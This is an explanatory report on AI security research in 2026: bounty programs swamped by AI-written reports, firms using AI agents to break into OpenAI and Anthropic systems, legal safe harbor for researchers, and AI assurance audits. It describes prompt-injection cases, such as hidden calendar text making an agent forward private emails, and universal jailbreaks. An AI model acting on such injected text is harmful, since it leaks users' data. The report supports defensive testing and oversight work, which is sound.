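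A public buyer funded by a levy looks like the best of these options for universal jailbreaks that could help someone build a weapon, because no company would bear all the harm from a disaster. A coordinator and decent bounties from each company may be enough for flaws like the one Guan found, since each company has to repair its own agent and its customers suffer most of the damage.

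## Bounty programs flooded by AI-written reports

Someone has to read and check each report, whoever pays for the flaw. In 2026 this work overwhelmed several bounty programs because AI tools had made reports easy to write and real flaws easier to find. Most of the affected programs cover conventional software, but AI developers rely on the same platforms to handle their reports.

### From curl to Google

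The maintainers of curl, a widely used free program for transferring data, had paid bounties since April 2019. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, published on January 26, 2026, lead developer Daniel Stenberg announced that the bounty would stop at the end of the month to try to reduce "terror reporting". According to Bugcrowd, none of the 20 reports the project had received early in the year identified a real vulnerability. But a Swedish news article quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties* mentions more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to corrections. The website CoClaw reports that curl went back to accepting submissions through HackerOne in February, without paying for them.

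Node.js restricted who could report vulnerabilities through HackerOne. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports the project, counted more than 30 invalid reports in about a month around the winter holidays. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* set a minimum of 1.0 on Signal, a score HackerOne gives researchers based on their past reports. From February 19, people without a score had to contact the security team on Slack instead.

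In March, Bugcrowd announced that its queues had grown by more than 334% in three weeks. A much smaller rise in submissions could cause that growth. For example, if 100 reports were waiting and staff cleared 300 a week, submissions would only have to rise 37%, from 300 to about 411 a week. Bugcrowd traced much of the increase to novices using AI tools and to automated systems that sent near-identical reports in bulk. It also blamed security firms that submitted reports from several accounts and used Bugcrowd's verdicts to train their own AI systems.

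Google changed the rules of its open-source bounty the same month. *Google Has Shut Down Part of its Open Source Bounty Program* (Rudra, 2026) reports that, for memory errors in the two highest tiers of projects, researchers had to reproduce the bug with an existing Google test or point to a fix that the maintainers had already accepted. Some outlets, including Privacy Guides in *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026), described the change more broadly, as a ban on AI-written reports. In April, Google stopped offering money or credit for product flaws in lower-priority projects.

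GitHub tightened its program twice. In May, it began requiring a working demonstration of real harm and replaced cash with company merchandise for low-risk findings. On July 27, it cut rewards in its public program by at least half at every severity level. Critical flaws, which used to earn $20,000 to $30,000 or more, now earn a fixed $10,000, while an invitation-only tier pays at least $30,000, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026).

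Google then froze part of its open-source bounty on October 1. In a statement quoted in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026), Google blamed "a significant rise in automated submissions" and said the vast majority were invalid. The freeze covers bugs in the projects themselves, such as the Go programming language. Google still accepts reports about how it builds and distributes the software, such as a leaked password that would let a stranger publish a new version. Flaws closely linked to its AI products go to a separate program, which the freeze doesn't affect. Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

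### Programs that paid more

Over the same period, some of the largest buyers increased their spending. Microsoft paid a record $20 million to 562 researchers, according to *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million* (Abdullahi, August 2026). That averages about $35,600 each, although a few people may have earned most of it. Google paid a record $17.1 million across its programs in 2025 and expects to pay more in 2026, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. Google has lowered some rewards for Chrome while raising those for Android.

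OpenAI's November increase in rewards was aimed at good reports as well as severe flaws. Pogorelec reports that the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average. OpenAI multiplies the base reward for well-documented reports and gives larger bonuses to researchers at higher tiers of a five-tier loyalty program. The $172,000 maximum includes these bonuses. OpenAI also paid the difference to people whose bounties it had awarded in the previous 30 days, so researchers who had reported promptly didn't lose out.

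Cutting bounties and raising them can both make sense when AI makes easy flaws cheaper to find. A company that can find those flaws with its own tools has less reason to pay outsiders for them. *Google praised AI for finding bugs* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Google's PageBreak agent has found more than 500 flaws of one common type in the company's web apps. But flaws that such tools miss are worth as much as before, and the people who can find them have other offers. Large companies can also afford the staff and software to handle reports, which small open-source projects often can't.

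### Worthless reports and too many good ones

Programs have always rejected most of the reports they receive. Sophos, a security company, has paid for 1,343 of the 7,091 reports sent to its public bounty since December 2017, or 19%. But bad reports have become easier to write. Bugcrowd explains that researchers once had to understand the code and reproduce a problem before they could describe it convincingly. AI tools now produce the description without that work, but a person still has to spend time checking it.

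Suppose a tool writes reports for 20 cents each and one in 500 is valid. Sending 500 costs $100, so a $500 reward leaves a profit of $400. If the program's staff spend 15 minutes on each report, they need 125 hours to review all 500 and find one flaw. Halving the reward would still leave the sender a profit of $150. A cut like GitHub's is unlikely to stop senders with the lowest costs unless the program also makes bad reports more expensive to submit.

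Other reports are true but unimportant. In March, Google complained about both invented bugs and genuine coding errors in places no attacker could reach. A program has to decide whether to accept reports of such errors. Narrowing the scope or reducing the reward deals with them better than banning careless senders.

Bounty programs can also receive more valid reports than maintainers can fix. HackerOne cited this problem when it paused the Internet Bug Bounty, Slashdot reported. For example, a project that can repair ten flaws a month needs a better filter if it receives 200 reports that month and only eight are valid. If it receives 30 valid reports a month, its backlog will grow by 20 flaws a month even with a perfect filter.

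That project needs people to write and test repairs. Google's Patch Rewards Program pays $100 to $15,000 for a repair only once it has stayed in a project for a month, so a careless AI-written repair is less likely to earn anything. The Linux Foundation has secured $12.5 million from Google, Anthropic, Amazon's AWS, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to daily.dev. The money will give maintainers AI tools to sort reports, which will help more with worthless reports than with a shortage of repairs.

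Stopping payments reduces the number of reports, but the flaws remain. If AI tools made those flaws easy for researchers to find, they probably made them easy for attackers to find too. Some projects may have no better option, but a program that pauses because it gets too many valid reports leaves its users in more danger than one that pauses because of junk.

The two problems can also occur together. GrapheneOS, which makes a security-focused version of Android, says that vulnerabilities found by AI inside and outside Google have "completely overwhelmed" the company and affected how it handles Android repairs. This is an outsider's account of a surplus of vulnerabilities, whereas Google attributed the October freeze to invalid reports.

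### What the remedies deter

Oyama and colleagues list rules that platforms and individual programs have introduced, including those of the platforms Immunefi and Cantina in the table.

| Remedy | Example | Whom it deters | Whom it may also keep out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working demonstration | GitHub requires proof of real harm | People who forward unchecked AI output | Finders who could prove the flaw only by attacking a real system |
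| Submission cap | Immunefi limits new accounts to one report a day until their first payment | Bulk senders | Newcomers with several real findings |
| Deposit | Cantina keeps the money if a report is spam | Senders who expect most reports to fail | People with little money or no bank account |
| Reputation score | Node.js requires a Signal of at least 1.0 | People with a poor record | Talented newcomers |
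| Identity check | Bugcrowd requires one for its managed bounties | People running many accounts | Researchers who need anonymity or live in excluded countries |
| Invitation | GitHub reserves its highest rewards for invited researchers | Anyone without a strong record | Specialists the company doesn't know |
| Automated triage | HackerOne offers AI tools that validate findings | Senders who rely on tired staff to miss mistakes | Finders whose unusual reports the software misjudges |

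A working demonstration is probably the best first requirement for conventional software, because it makes the sender do the work that AI allowed them to skip. But this requirement can be too strict. When the security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys, bounty staff closed the reports without payment because they wanted proof that the keys could be exploited, which GitGuardian could have provided only by carrying out an attack.

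Deposits cost bulk senders the most. In the example above, each report earns an average of $1 before costs, so even a $50 deposit would make bulk sending unprofitable if the platform kept it for nearly every bad report. Cantina refunds the deposit when it rejects an honest report, so an honest researcher loses it only if staff mistake the report for spam. If that happened once in 20 reports, the average cost would be $2.50 per report.

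Lower rewards won't deter the firms that were training AI systems on Bugcrowd's verdicts, because they may not care about bounties. They want a free expert opinion on each report, and they get one even when it is negative. In May, Bugcrowd limited how many verdicts they can collect by introducing identity checks and capping the number of reports that accounts with a poor record can have in progress at a time. Programs that accept reports without paying for them don't require the identity check, so that newcomers still have a place to start.

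A strict reputation requirement can shut out newcomers, who need accepted reports to earn a score and a score to submit reports. Programs could miss bugs as a result, given that a few strong newcomers accounted for much of the increase in bugs after Google raised its rewards in 2024. Newcomers can still reach Node.js through Slack, but this takes extra effort and depends on somebody there answering. Bugcrowd is less strict and moves researchers with a record of accurate reports to the front of the queue. Newcomers can still report, though an urgent flaw they find may wait behind a trivial one from a trusted researcher.

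Automated triage saves the most labor when nearly all reports are worthless. If a program receives 1,000 reports and 40 are valid, software that rejects 95% of the worthless reports and 5% of the valid ones would leave staff with 86 to review, 38 of them valid. It would also reject two reports of real flaws, possibly severe ones, so someone should regularly check a sample of the rejected reports.

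Bugcrowd advises against using software to detect AI-written text, because detectors make too many mistakes and some of the best researchers use AI. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, also reports a rise in "higher quality" AI-assisted submissions, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Both companies sell triage, but GitHub, a buyer, takes the same view. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, stopped paying bounties but still accepts reports that people have checked by hand and can support with screenshots, according to heise online's *Due to AI*. Screenshots are easy to fake, so they are weaker proof than a demonstration that staff can repeat.

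### Flaws that nobody reported

The announcements cover only the reports that projects received. After curl ended its bounty, a researcher who might have looked for flaws in it could have gone to a paying program instead, and curl's maintainers couldn't have known. Oyama and colleagues note that Stenberg acknowledged, months before ending the bounty, that even reducing the reward would drive away some highly skilled researchers. Nobody has published an estimate of how many real flaws in curl have gone unreported as a result.

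Oyama and colleagues calculated how much data a company would need to detect the effects of stricter rules. In their main example, it would need 13 reports to detect the fall in valid severe reports, but 112 breaches to detect the resulting rise in successful attacks. Few companies would stay in business long enough to record that many breaches. A company could therefore see within months that it was receiving fewer valid severe reports and still not know whether its users were in more danger.

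Even the visible evidence is incomplete. Google gave no number for "the vast majority", and an overworked team may reject valid reports along with bad ones. Projects that close their bounties also get more news coverage than projects that cope and keep theirs open, so these cases don't show how common closures are.

Google could produce better evidence when it reopens the frozen part of its program. It could then check the project's version history to see whether each newly reported flaw already existed during the freeze. The number that did would be a rough upper limit on how many of these flaws the program missed because of it, since researchers might not have found all of them earlier without the freeze. An independent review of a random sample of rejected reports would help show how many real flaws the program had dismissed.

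### Harder cases in AI models

Before the flood, reports about AI products were of ordinary quality. In the first year of Google's rewards for flaws in generative AI, it received more than 140 reports, and about one in six led to a product change. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) describes this rate as similar to that of Google's other bounties.

Some AI flaws are easy to check automatically. If someone reports that a web page can make an agent forward private emails, software can load the page 20 times in a test account and count the emails forwarded. A made-up attack would fail this test before anyone had to read the report. Checking whether a jailbreak produces dangerous information is harder, because a fluent answer may be wrong and confirming it may require a specialist. A triage system that missed successful jailbreaks at the same rate as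 FAR.AI's scoring software would reject nearly one in four real findings.

Bounty programs can disagree about whether a behavior counts as a flaw, even when a report demonstrates it perfectly. Under GitHub's rules, users are responsible for prompt injection if they chose to give the malicious content to an AI tool. OpenAI's safety bounty covers malicious web text that reliably hijacks its agent. GitHub's position makes sense for someone who downloads and runs a stranger's program, but it is less convincing for AI agents, because people use them to read material they haven't checked.

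Bounty programs for AI models may also receive more surplus reports than those for conventional software. Someone with tools like FAR.AI's could easily find dozens of universal jailbreaks for a weakly protected model and report them all. Neither proof requirements nor deposits would stop them, because the reports would be valid. The developer could first fix one jailbreak, then rerun the others against the new version and pay separately only for those that still worked.

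This would reward variety instead of volume, but a finder's income would depend on the developer's repair. A developer could block a whole subject, including harmless questions, and then treat every remaining report as a duplicate. To prevent this, the program could let a repair reduce a reward only if it leaves the model's answers to an agreed set of harmless questions intact.

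## Uninvited tests of AI companies and legal protection for researchers

Filters against junk reports don't help when a skilled researcher finds a real flaw but goes further than the company allowed. In 2026 two security firms got into internal systems at OpenAI and Anthropic, in both cases through software the AI company hadn't written. OpenAI paid for part of the work, while Anthropic accused the testers of breaking its rules.

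### Hacktron and OpenAI

Hacktron, a small Indian firm that sells security tools, spent a few months looking for flaws at leading AI developers, according to *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026). Three of its researchers, Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini, then combined a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's public help forum with another in OpenAI's own login system.

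*Hacking OpenAI* (2026) is the researchers' own account of the break-in. On July 25 they took over several employees' ChatGPT accounts, which gave them access to OpenAI's internal code and possibly to other connected services. To prove they had access to the code without learning anything sensitive, they used one employee's account to propose a harmless change to it. They gained internal access less than 72 hours after they started looking.

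OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the report and paid $6,500 on September 1, according to The Hacker News. OpenAI said it was paying only for the flaw on its own side, not for what the team had done to the forum software. It paid even though the team had demonstrated the flaw by going through the forum, which the bounty program didn't cover.

The payment was small for access to a leading AI company's code. Kanchwala says in *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* that Hacktron spent less than $3,000 on AI usage, which left at least $3,500 for the work of three people. OpenAI later raised its rewards, but too late to benefit them. However, a firm that sells security tools also gains from publicity, and Hacktron got plenty, including CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*.

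The case also shows that strict scopes can keep researchers from finding flaws that attackers, who ignore scopes, could exploit. A researcher who had stayed within OpenAI's scope would have had no reason to look for the forum flaw, which Bradbury reports affected dozens of other major online services.

These tests are also getting easier. An earlier version of Anthropic's Claude helped Hacktron find the forum flaw but couldn't turn it into a reliable attack. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, the team had a working attack overnight. AI companies should therefore expect more people to attempt such tests, including some who are less careful than Hacktron.

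### Cathedral and Anthropic

Cathedral, a startup founded by former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency, sells AI security tools to companies and the US government. In October 2026 it disclosed that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. Anthropic confirmed limited access to its sales, human resources and IT systems (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*).

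The Washington Post reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Post's findings, says the agents worked under Anthropic's bounty program and entered through flaws in business software that other companies also use. The agents reached meeting notes, salary and job offer details, and internal messages about advanced AI models.

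Anthropic said the systems also held some business contacts and basic user account records. It said Cathedral did not reach customers' conversations with its models, the code of its AI systems or the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and staff cut off access the same day. Anthropic found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. It disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed repairs and informed federal officials.

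The two companies disagree about what the test showed. Cathedral's draft described a serious gap between what attackers can now do and the defenses around some of America's most sensitive technology. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security. Each has an interest in its own version, since Cathedral sells protection against such attacks and Anthropic wants customers to trust it with their data. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the software company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Post's invitation. He thought Cathedral had found significant problems of a kind many companies struggle with, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

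Anthropic also said that Cathedral spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software, and turned to the suppliers' products only after failing. This fits the 12-hour figure if Cathedral counted only the time spent on the successful route. The failed attempts are weak evidence that Anthropic's own software is secure, which a headline about 12 hours omits.

The more serious accusation is that Cathedral didn't fully follow the bounty rules or honestly disclose everything it had done inside Anthropic's systems. Cathedral says it followed good research practice and accessed as little data as possible. Outsiders can't settle this without knowing which rules Anthropic means and seeing both sides' logs. 凤凰网 mentions no payment to Cathedral.

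OpenAI responded to the growing interest in such tests by inviting more of them. In November it planned an AI-assisted security sprint with outside researchers, according to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026). Hacktron announces in a banner on its website, above Pedhapati's *How an OpenAI Model Hacked Hugging Face*, that OpenAI is now working with the firm to find vulnerabilities. Such an agreement can settle in advance which systems the testers may enter, which was unclear or disputed in both break-ins.

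### What a researcher risks

Most people who study AI flaws type prompts into a chatbot from their own accounts, without ever entering a company's internal network. Even this can get them into trouble. Kevin Klyman, Sayash Kapoor and Shayne Longpre set out the dangers in a policy memo, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024).

The most immediate danger to researchers is an account ban. A chatbot's answers, unlike a public web page, are available only to people with access to the service, so a company can end a study without going to court by closing the researcher's account. The researcher may also have broken a contract, because the terms of service at leading AI companies prohibited much safety research when the memo appeared. For example, testing whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon requires asking it for something the terms forbid.

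The memo names two American statutes: the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which deals with unauthorized access to computers, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works. Klyman and colleagues argue that liability under these laws has already discouraged research on social media. They wanted a copyright exemption for AI safety research, which the US Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner also supported. But they warned that an exemption alone wouldn't reassure researchers, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would still apply.

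Even a small legal risk can outweigh a bounty. If a researcher sees a 1% chance of a dispute that would cost $50,000, the expected cost is $500, as much as the average of the first payouts in OpenAI's safety bounty. A company could attract more reports by removing that risk than by adding a few hundred dollars to the bounty. A student or freelancer who couldn't pay $50,000 would probably value the protection even more.

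Academics already publish plenty of research on AI flaws, but according to the memo, much of it comes from groups with direct connections to the companies they assess. Thousands of other researchers may be unwilling to risk breaking the terms of service. If so, the published work over-represents people with a reason to stay on good terms with the developers.

### The case for a safe harbor

In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities. Klyman and colleagues found that, a year later, few had done much about it. By then, more than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter asking for a safe harbor. Its signatories pointed out that people who test conventional software already had voluntary promises from companies, established norms for disclosure and some protection from the Justice Department,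 while people who test AI models for safety had little of this.

The memo asked Congress for two changes. The first was to extend a planned Defense Department bounty for AI models to cover unsafe behavior as well as security vulnerabilities. The draft text also told the department to ensure, where appropriate, that its contracts allowed suppliers' products to be tested under the bounty, so a company that wanted such a contract would have to accept the testing. The second was to add AI services to a safe harbor for social media research proposed in a bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act.

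Companies could promise not to punish researchers without any action by Congress, but some told Klyman and colleagues that they wouldn't change their policies until the government made them. Their lawyers saw a risk in making such a promise and no legal duty to make it.

Some companies have since promised researchers legal protection anyway. OpenAI was offering safe harbor for reports about its models by mid-2024. It now authorizes testing that follows the rules of its security bounty, which require researchers to respect privacy, report promptly and keep the details confidential until its security team agrees to release them. To be protected, researchers therefore have to give OpenAI some control over when the public learns of a flaw.

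Governments have mostly encouraged such promises. CISA's 2026 guide, for example, recommends that companies offer safe harbor, but this does not change the law. A company's promise covers only its own legal claims. The company can't waive the rights of a supplier whose software the researcher entered, and its promise doesn't bind a prosecutor. Researchers who work across borders, as Hacktron's did, may have to consider the laws of more than one country.

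Rules about payment can add to the uncertainty. OpenAI says it may reward reports of safety flaws outside its listed categories case by case. That is a reasonable way to decide payment, since a company can't predict every useful report, but a bad way to grant legal protection, because researchers need to know before a test whether they are allowed to run it. Companies should therefore state separately what they permit and what they pay for. For example, a company might let anyone test for hallucinations from their own account but not pay for reports of them.

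### What companies have to fear

The memo asserts that safety testing adds no safety risk, because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway and a safe harbor would protect only research done under strict rules. The first reason is overstated, because an adversary may find a flaw years later or never, while a test creates a written method that someone could leak. The second reason is better, but its strength depends entirely on the rules.

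Companies worry that attackers will abuse a safe harbor. The Cathedral activity that Anthropic's monitoring flagged would have looked much the same whether it came from researchers or thieves. If protection applied to anyone who claimed to be doing research after getting caught, thieves would make that claim too. A company could lose a great deal if its security team hesitated for a day because the intruder might be a researcher.

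The other worry is that a test can invade the privacy of people who never agreed to it. Opening an employee's salary record intrudes on that employee's privacy even if the tester closes the file at once. The company may also have to investigate every record the tester could have opened, since it can't take a stranger's word about which ones were. If a flaw exposes 50,000 customer records and the tester looks at two, the company still has to establish that the tester didn't open the other 49,998.

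Both worries are far weaker for tests that only involve prompts. Someone who asks a chatbot forbidden questions from an ordinary account doesn't see anyone else's data. The danger is in the chatbot's answers, and rules about publication can deal with that. A safe harbor for this research could therefore be broad, while one for entering internal systems needs tighter conditions.

### Conditions for protecting testers

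Identity checks would make it harder for attackers to pose as researchers. Testers could register with a bounty platform before they start, and the platform could identify them to the company by number instead of name. A security team that noticed something strange could ask the platform whether a registered tester was responsible, and the platform would reveal the name only if the tester broke the rules. An attacker could register too, but would leave a record that connects them to the break-in. The company should still cut off access before asking who is responsible, as Anthropic did.

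Limits on data should make the least intrusive proof the most profitable. Bounty programs sometimes encourage more intrusive proof instead. GitHub, for instance, wants researchers to demonstrate real harm, which can tempt them to open more files. Hacktron's harmless code change was a good compromise, although it still required taking over real employees' accounts. Companies could do better by placing dummy files in their payroll, sales and code systems and accepting the contents as full proof of access. Like the planted flaws in contests, these files would let a tester show how far an attacker could get without exposing real data.

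Companies need notice both before and after a test. They learn from registration that somebody may be testing, and a deadline for reporting of, say, 24 hours after gaining access would stop testers from exploring for weeks first. The report should include a complete log, which is easy to produce when AI agents do the work because software can record every command. If Anthropic and Cathedral had agreed to give their logs to an independent reviewer, the reviewer could have compared them and largely settled whether Cathedral disclosed everything.

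Testers should also be required to stop once they have proved access, reached a system they have no permission to enter, or heard from the company. A written promise to stop isn't enough when testers use AI agents, because an agent can try many systems in 12 hours while its owner sleeps. The software should block access to any system that isn't on an approved list and require a person's approval to add one.

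The table applies these conditions to some invented tests.

| What the tester does | Protected? |
| --- | --- |
| Asks a chatbot 200 forbidden questions from their own account | Yes |
| Copies a dummy file from the payroll system and reports it that day | Yes |
| Opens ten real salary records to show that the flaw is serious | No, because the dummy file was enough |
| Discovers that the flaw leads to a supplier's server, stops, and reports it | Yes |
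| Keeps the access for two weeks to see whether anyone notices | No |

The fourth test is the hardest to protect in practice. An AI company can promise not to sue, but its supplier may still want to sue a stranger who came close to its server. Both the Hacktron and Cathedral break-ins relied on software from outside the AI company. Developers could require suppliers to accept good-faith testing as a condition of doing business, and list those that agree. A small supplier would probably accept this to keep a large customer, but one that sells to thousands of companies could refuse, and then only a law could protect the researcher.

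## How flaw finding fits into the market for AI assurance

Legal protection may bring in more reports, but a hospital can't judge from a list of repaired flaws whether an AI agent is good enough to handle its email. An assurer tries to answer that question, and a bounty supplies only part of what the assurer needs.

### What a bounty leaves out and what it adds

An assurer needs a claim specific enough to be proven false, such as "our agent never emails a new recipient without the user's approval" rather than "our agent is secure." A bounty's scope lists what the company will pay for but sets no standard for how well the system should perform, so it can't replace such a claim. The assurer also needs to know what the testing covered, which a count of paid reports doesn't show.

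Some of the evidence an assurer needs is inside the company. An outsider can prove that an attack works, but usually can't tell how many customers it has affected or whether staff already knew about it. The assurer then has to weigh all the evidence, including what favors the company, and reach a conclusion. Bounty hunters have no reason to do this, since nobody pays them for reporting that a system worked.

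A correct finding about one system can also mislead people about the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) calls this an abstraction error. For example, testers may find that a public chatbot is well protected and never learn about a riskier model that only staff use, or the company may relax a filter the week after the test. Bounties are especially prone to such errors because they mostly cover products that outsiders can reach.

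Bounties have some advantages over a hired team. The company doesn't choose who takes part in an open bounty, and finders who embarrass it have no contract to lose, although it still writes the rules and sets the rewards. A crowd also brings more varied ideas than a few specialists with similar training, and it can keep searching for as long as the product is on sale, while an assurer may have only a few weeks. Brundage and colleagues regard bounties as an extension of penetration testing, in which hired testers attack a system with its owner's permission. They want audits to include loosely structured attacks as well as standard tests, because standard tests may miss new kinds of failure.

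### From a bounty report to an opinion

Suppose a company sells an agent that uses 12 tools to work with email, calendars and files, and the company makes the claim above about new recipients. A bounty hunter reports that hidden text in a calendar invitation makes the agent forward private emails to a stranger in 14 of 20 attempts. The company pays the hunter $5,000.

The assurer repeats the attack on the version that customers use. One success disproves the claim, because the company said "never". But the report doesn't show how far the problem extends. With access to the code, the assurer finds that three of the 12 tools lack the approval check, including two that no bounty hunter had mentioned. Staff missed this because they had attacked the agent with malicious web pages but never with invitations, as the company's test plan shows.

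The company adds the check to all three tools. The assurer then tries 300 new attacks, 25 through each tool, and all of them fail. If the attacks are a random sample from a larger collection, the assurer can say with 95% confidence that less than about 1% of that collection would work. For any single tool, though, 25 failures only rule out success rates above about 11% with the same confidence. Neither figure covers methods outside the collection, just as a contest that finds no flaws is little evidence of what people would find if they searched longer or differently.

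The assurer could now give a limited opinion that the current version asks for approval in all 12 tools and withstood 300 attacks. The opinion should add that the claim was false until the repair, that nobody tested the phone app, and that the opinion lapses if the company adds a tool. The bounty stays open, and if someone gets around the check in August, the company tells the assurer, who suspends the opinion and investigates. Brundage and colleagues recommend such automatic downgrades whenever an assumption behind an opinion stops being true.

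The bounty report contained an idea that the company's own testers had missed and the assurer might have missed too. The assurer should also read the reports that the company rejected, because a company can make its record look better by ruling inconvenient findings out of scope.

### Who buys assurance in Britain

*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), has the most detailed figures on this market. It estimates that 524 firms supply AI assurance in the UK, employing about 12,572 people and adding £1.01 billion a year to the economy. Only 84 of these firms specialize in assurance, and they account for £0.36 billion of that amount. The largest group is 225 AI developers. The total also includes training, consulting and software tools, so it greatly overstates how much independent examination takes place.

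The specialist firms sell mainly to financial services, life sciences and pharmaceutical companies, which are used to having outsiders check their work. Most customers want to protect their reputations. Many other companies don't know what they would be buying. In a survey of 1,347 business leaders, 98% were familiar with risk assessments but only 35% with red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Only 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing UK rules.

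Customers also struggle to judge quality. DSIT cites a World Privacy Forum study in which 38% of the AI governance tools examined mentioned, recommended or used problematic measures. If buyers can't distinguish a careful assurer from a superficial one, many will choose the cheaper one, and careful assurers will find it hard to charge for their extra work.

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit of companies, academics and civil society groups, reached similar conclusions in March 2026. It wrote in *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* that demand comes from regulation, liability and market expectations, and should grow as assurers improve and more people understand the risks of AI. Respondents to a poll reported in its *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* also favored government action. Of the 76 respondents, 46% chose legislation and 41% chose greater transparency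 through registers and incident reports. Assurance providers told DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, that regulators could help create demand. Providers would profit from rules that create demand, but the survey results suggest they are right that many companies won't buy assurance unprompted.

Government forecasts of the market's size vary widely. In 2024 DSIT projected £6.53 billion by 2035 if growth continued at roughly the rate of the previous five years. A year later, the UK government's roadmap projected more than £18.8 billion by the same date, provided that barriers to AI adoption come down. The first forecast requires growth of about 18% a year for 11 years and the second about 30%. Both come from a department that wants the industry to grow. Current demand is also uncertain. DSIT estimates that customers might already be willing to spend between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion more.

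### The access that assurers lack

Developers know the most about their own systems, which helps explain why they are the largest suppliers of assurance. But people in DSIT's focus groups said they wouldn't trust assurance that came only from a developer with a profit motive. Customers may trust independent assurers, but developers often don't let them see enough of their systems.

According to the UK government, an assurer may need training data, the model and its parameters, records of changes and monitoring, and documents about who makes decisions. Some companies hold these back because they want to protect trade secrets, are in a hurry to sell, or don't appreciate the risks. Others hand over more than the assurer needs, which creates a new security risk. The government has asked a group of professional and standards bodies to work out what information each type of assurance requires.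 It has also set aside £11 million for new assurance methods.

One technical solution is a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment where an assurer can test a model without copying it and the developer can't see the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, but Brundage and colleagues note that the trials used only small systems that weren't in commercial use. Partnership on AI thinks that customer pressure may persuade some developers to give assurers access, but that governments may have to require it.

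### Four levels of assurance

Miles Brundage, whose 2020 paper recommended bias and safety bounties, now proposes with his co-authors a more ambitious system in which outside auditors would examine leading AI companies as a whole, including their computing hardware, internal models and decision-making. Each audit would state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers know how far to trust its conclusion. The costs in the table are loose estimates.

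| Level | Length and cost | What auditors examine | What they could still miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | One system, with safeguards on and off, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Key systems in more depth, samples of training logs, incident records, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; deliberate concealment |
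| AAL-3, high | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year | All models and their inner workings, and any decision or process | Sabotaged monitoring tools; collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | Everything in AAL-3, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections | Evasion methods unknown to the designers of the checks |

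An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor might repeat some of the company's tests and confirm that it followed its release procedure. AAL-4 is meant for cases where the auditor must assume the company will cheat, such as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

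Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for every company whose models are within about a year of the best, and soon AAL-2 for the most advanced of them. When they published the proposal in January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment.

Bounties are useful at both ends of this scale. Reports from ordinary bounty hunters could give an AAL-1 auditor attacks to try. At AAL-4, the proposal includes rewards for whistleblowers who report stolen models or unexplained use of computing power, which even a large team of inspectors might overlook.

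A high assurance level doesn't mean that a company is safe, since an AAL-3 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that the company's safeguards are poor. The level also doesn't determine which standards the company has to meet. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that existing laws contain few substantive standards to audit against, so an auditor may have little to check except the company's own promises, as in Illinois.

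Skilled auditors are also scarce. By the paper's estimate, specialist nonprofits and government institutes probably employ only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the most advanced AI systems. Several co-authors work for such organizations, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would benefit from more demand for audits. The levels are still useful, and the table states unusually plainly what each kind of audit would miss.

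### An assurance framework tried on two systems

Most organizations that use AI don't build frontier models and need a cheaper form of assurance. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a process that a team at Carnegie Mellon University designed for them. The paper distinguishes assurance, which examines how people built a system as well as the results, from auditing.

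The assurer first identifies the leaders, designers, developers, deployers and users of the system, and the people it affects. The assurer interviews them about each stage of the work, from the decision to build the system to its monitoring in use, and collects the data, code and documents. A scoring guide then rates the process and the results at each stage, from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The final report gives the system one of four grades:

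1. The assurer didn't have enough access to evaluate the system.
2. The system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. The system meets the baseline, but the evidence doesn't show that it follows best practice.
4. The system follows best practice and meets the highest industry standards.

The first grade is a good idea, because it stops a company from hiding a refusal of access behind a vague report.

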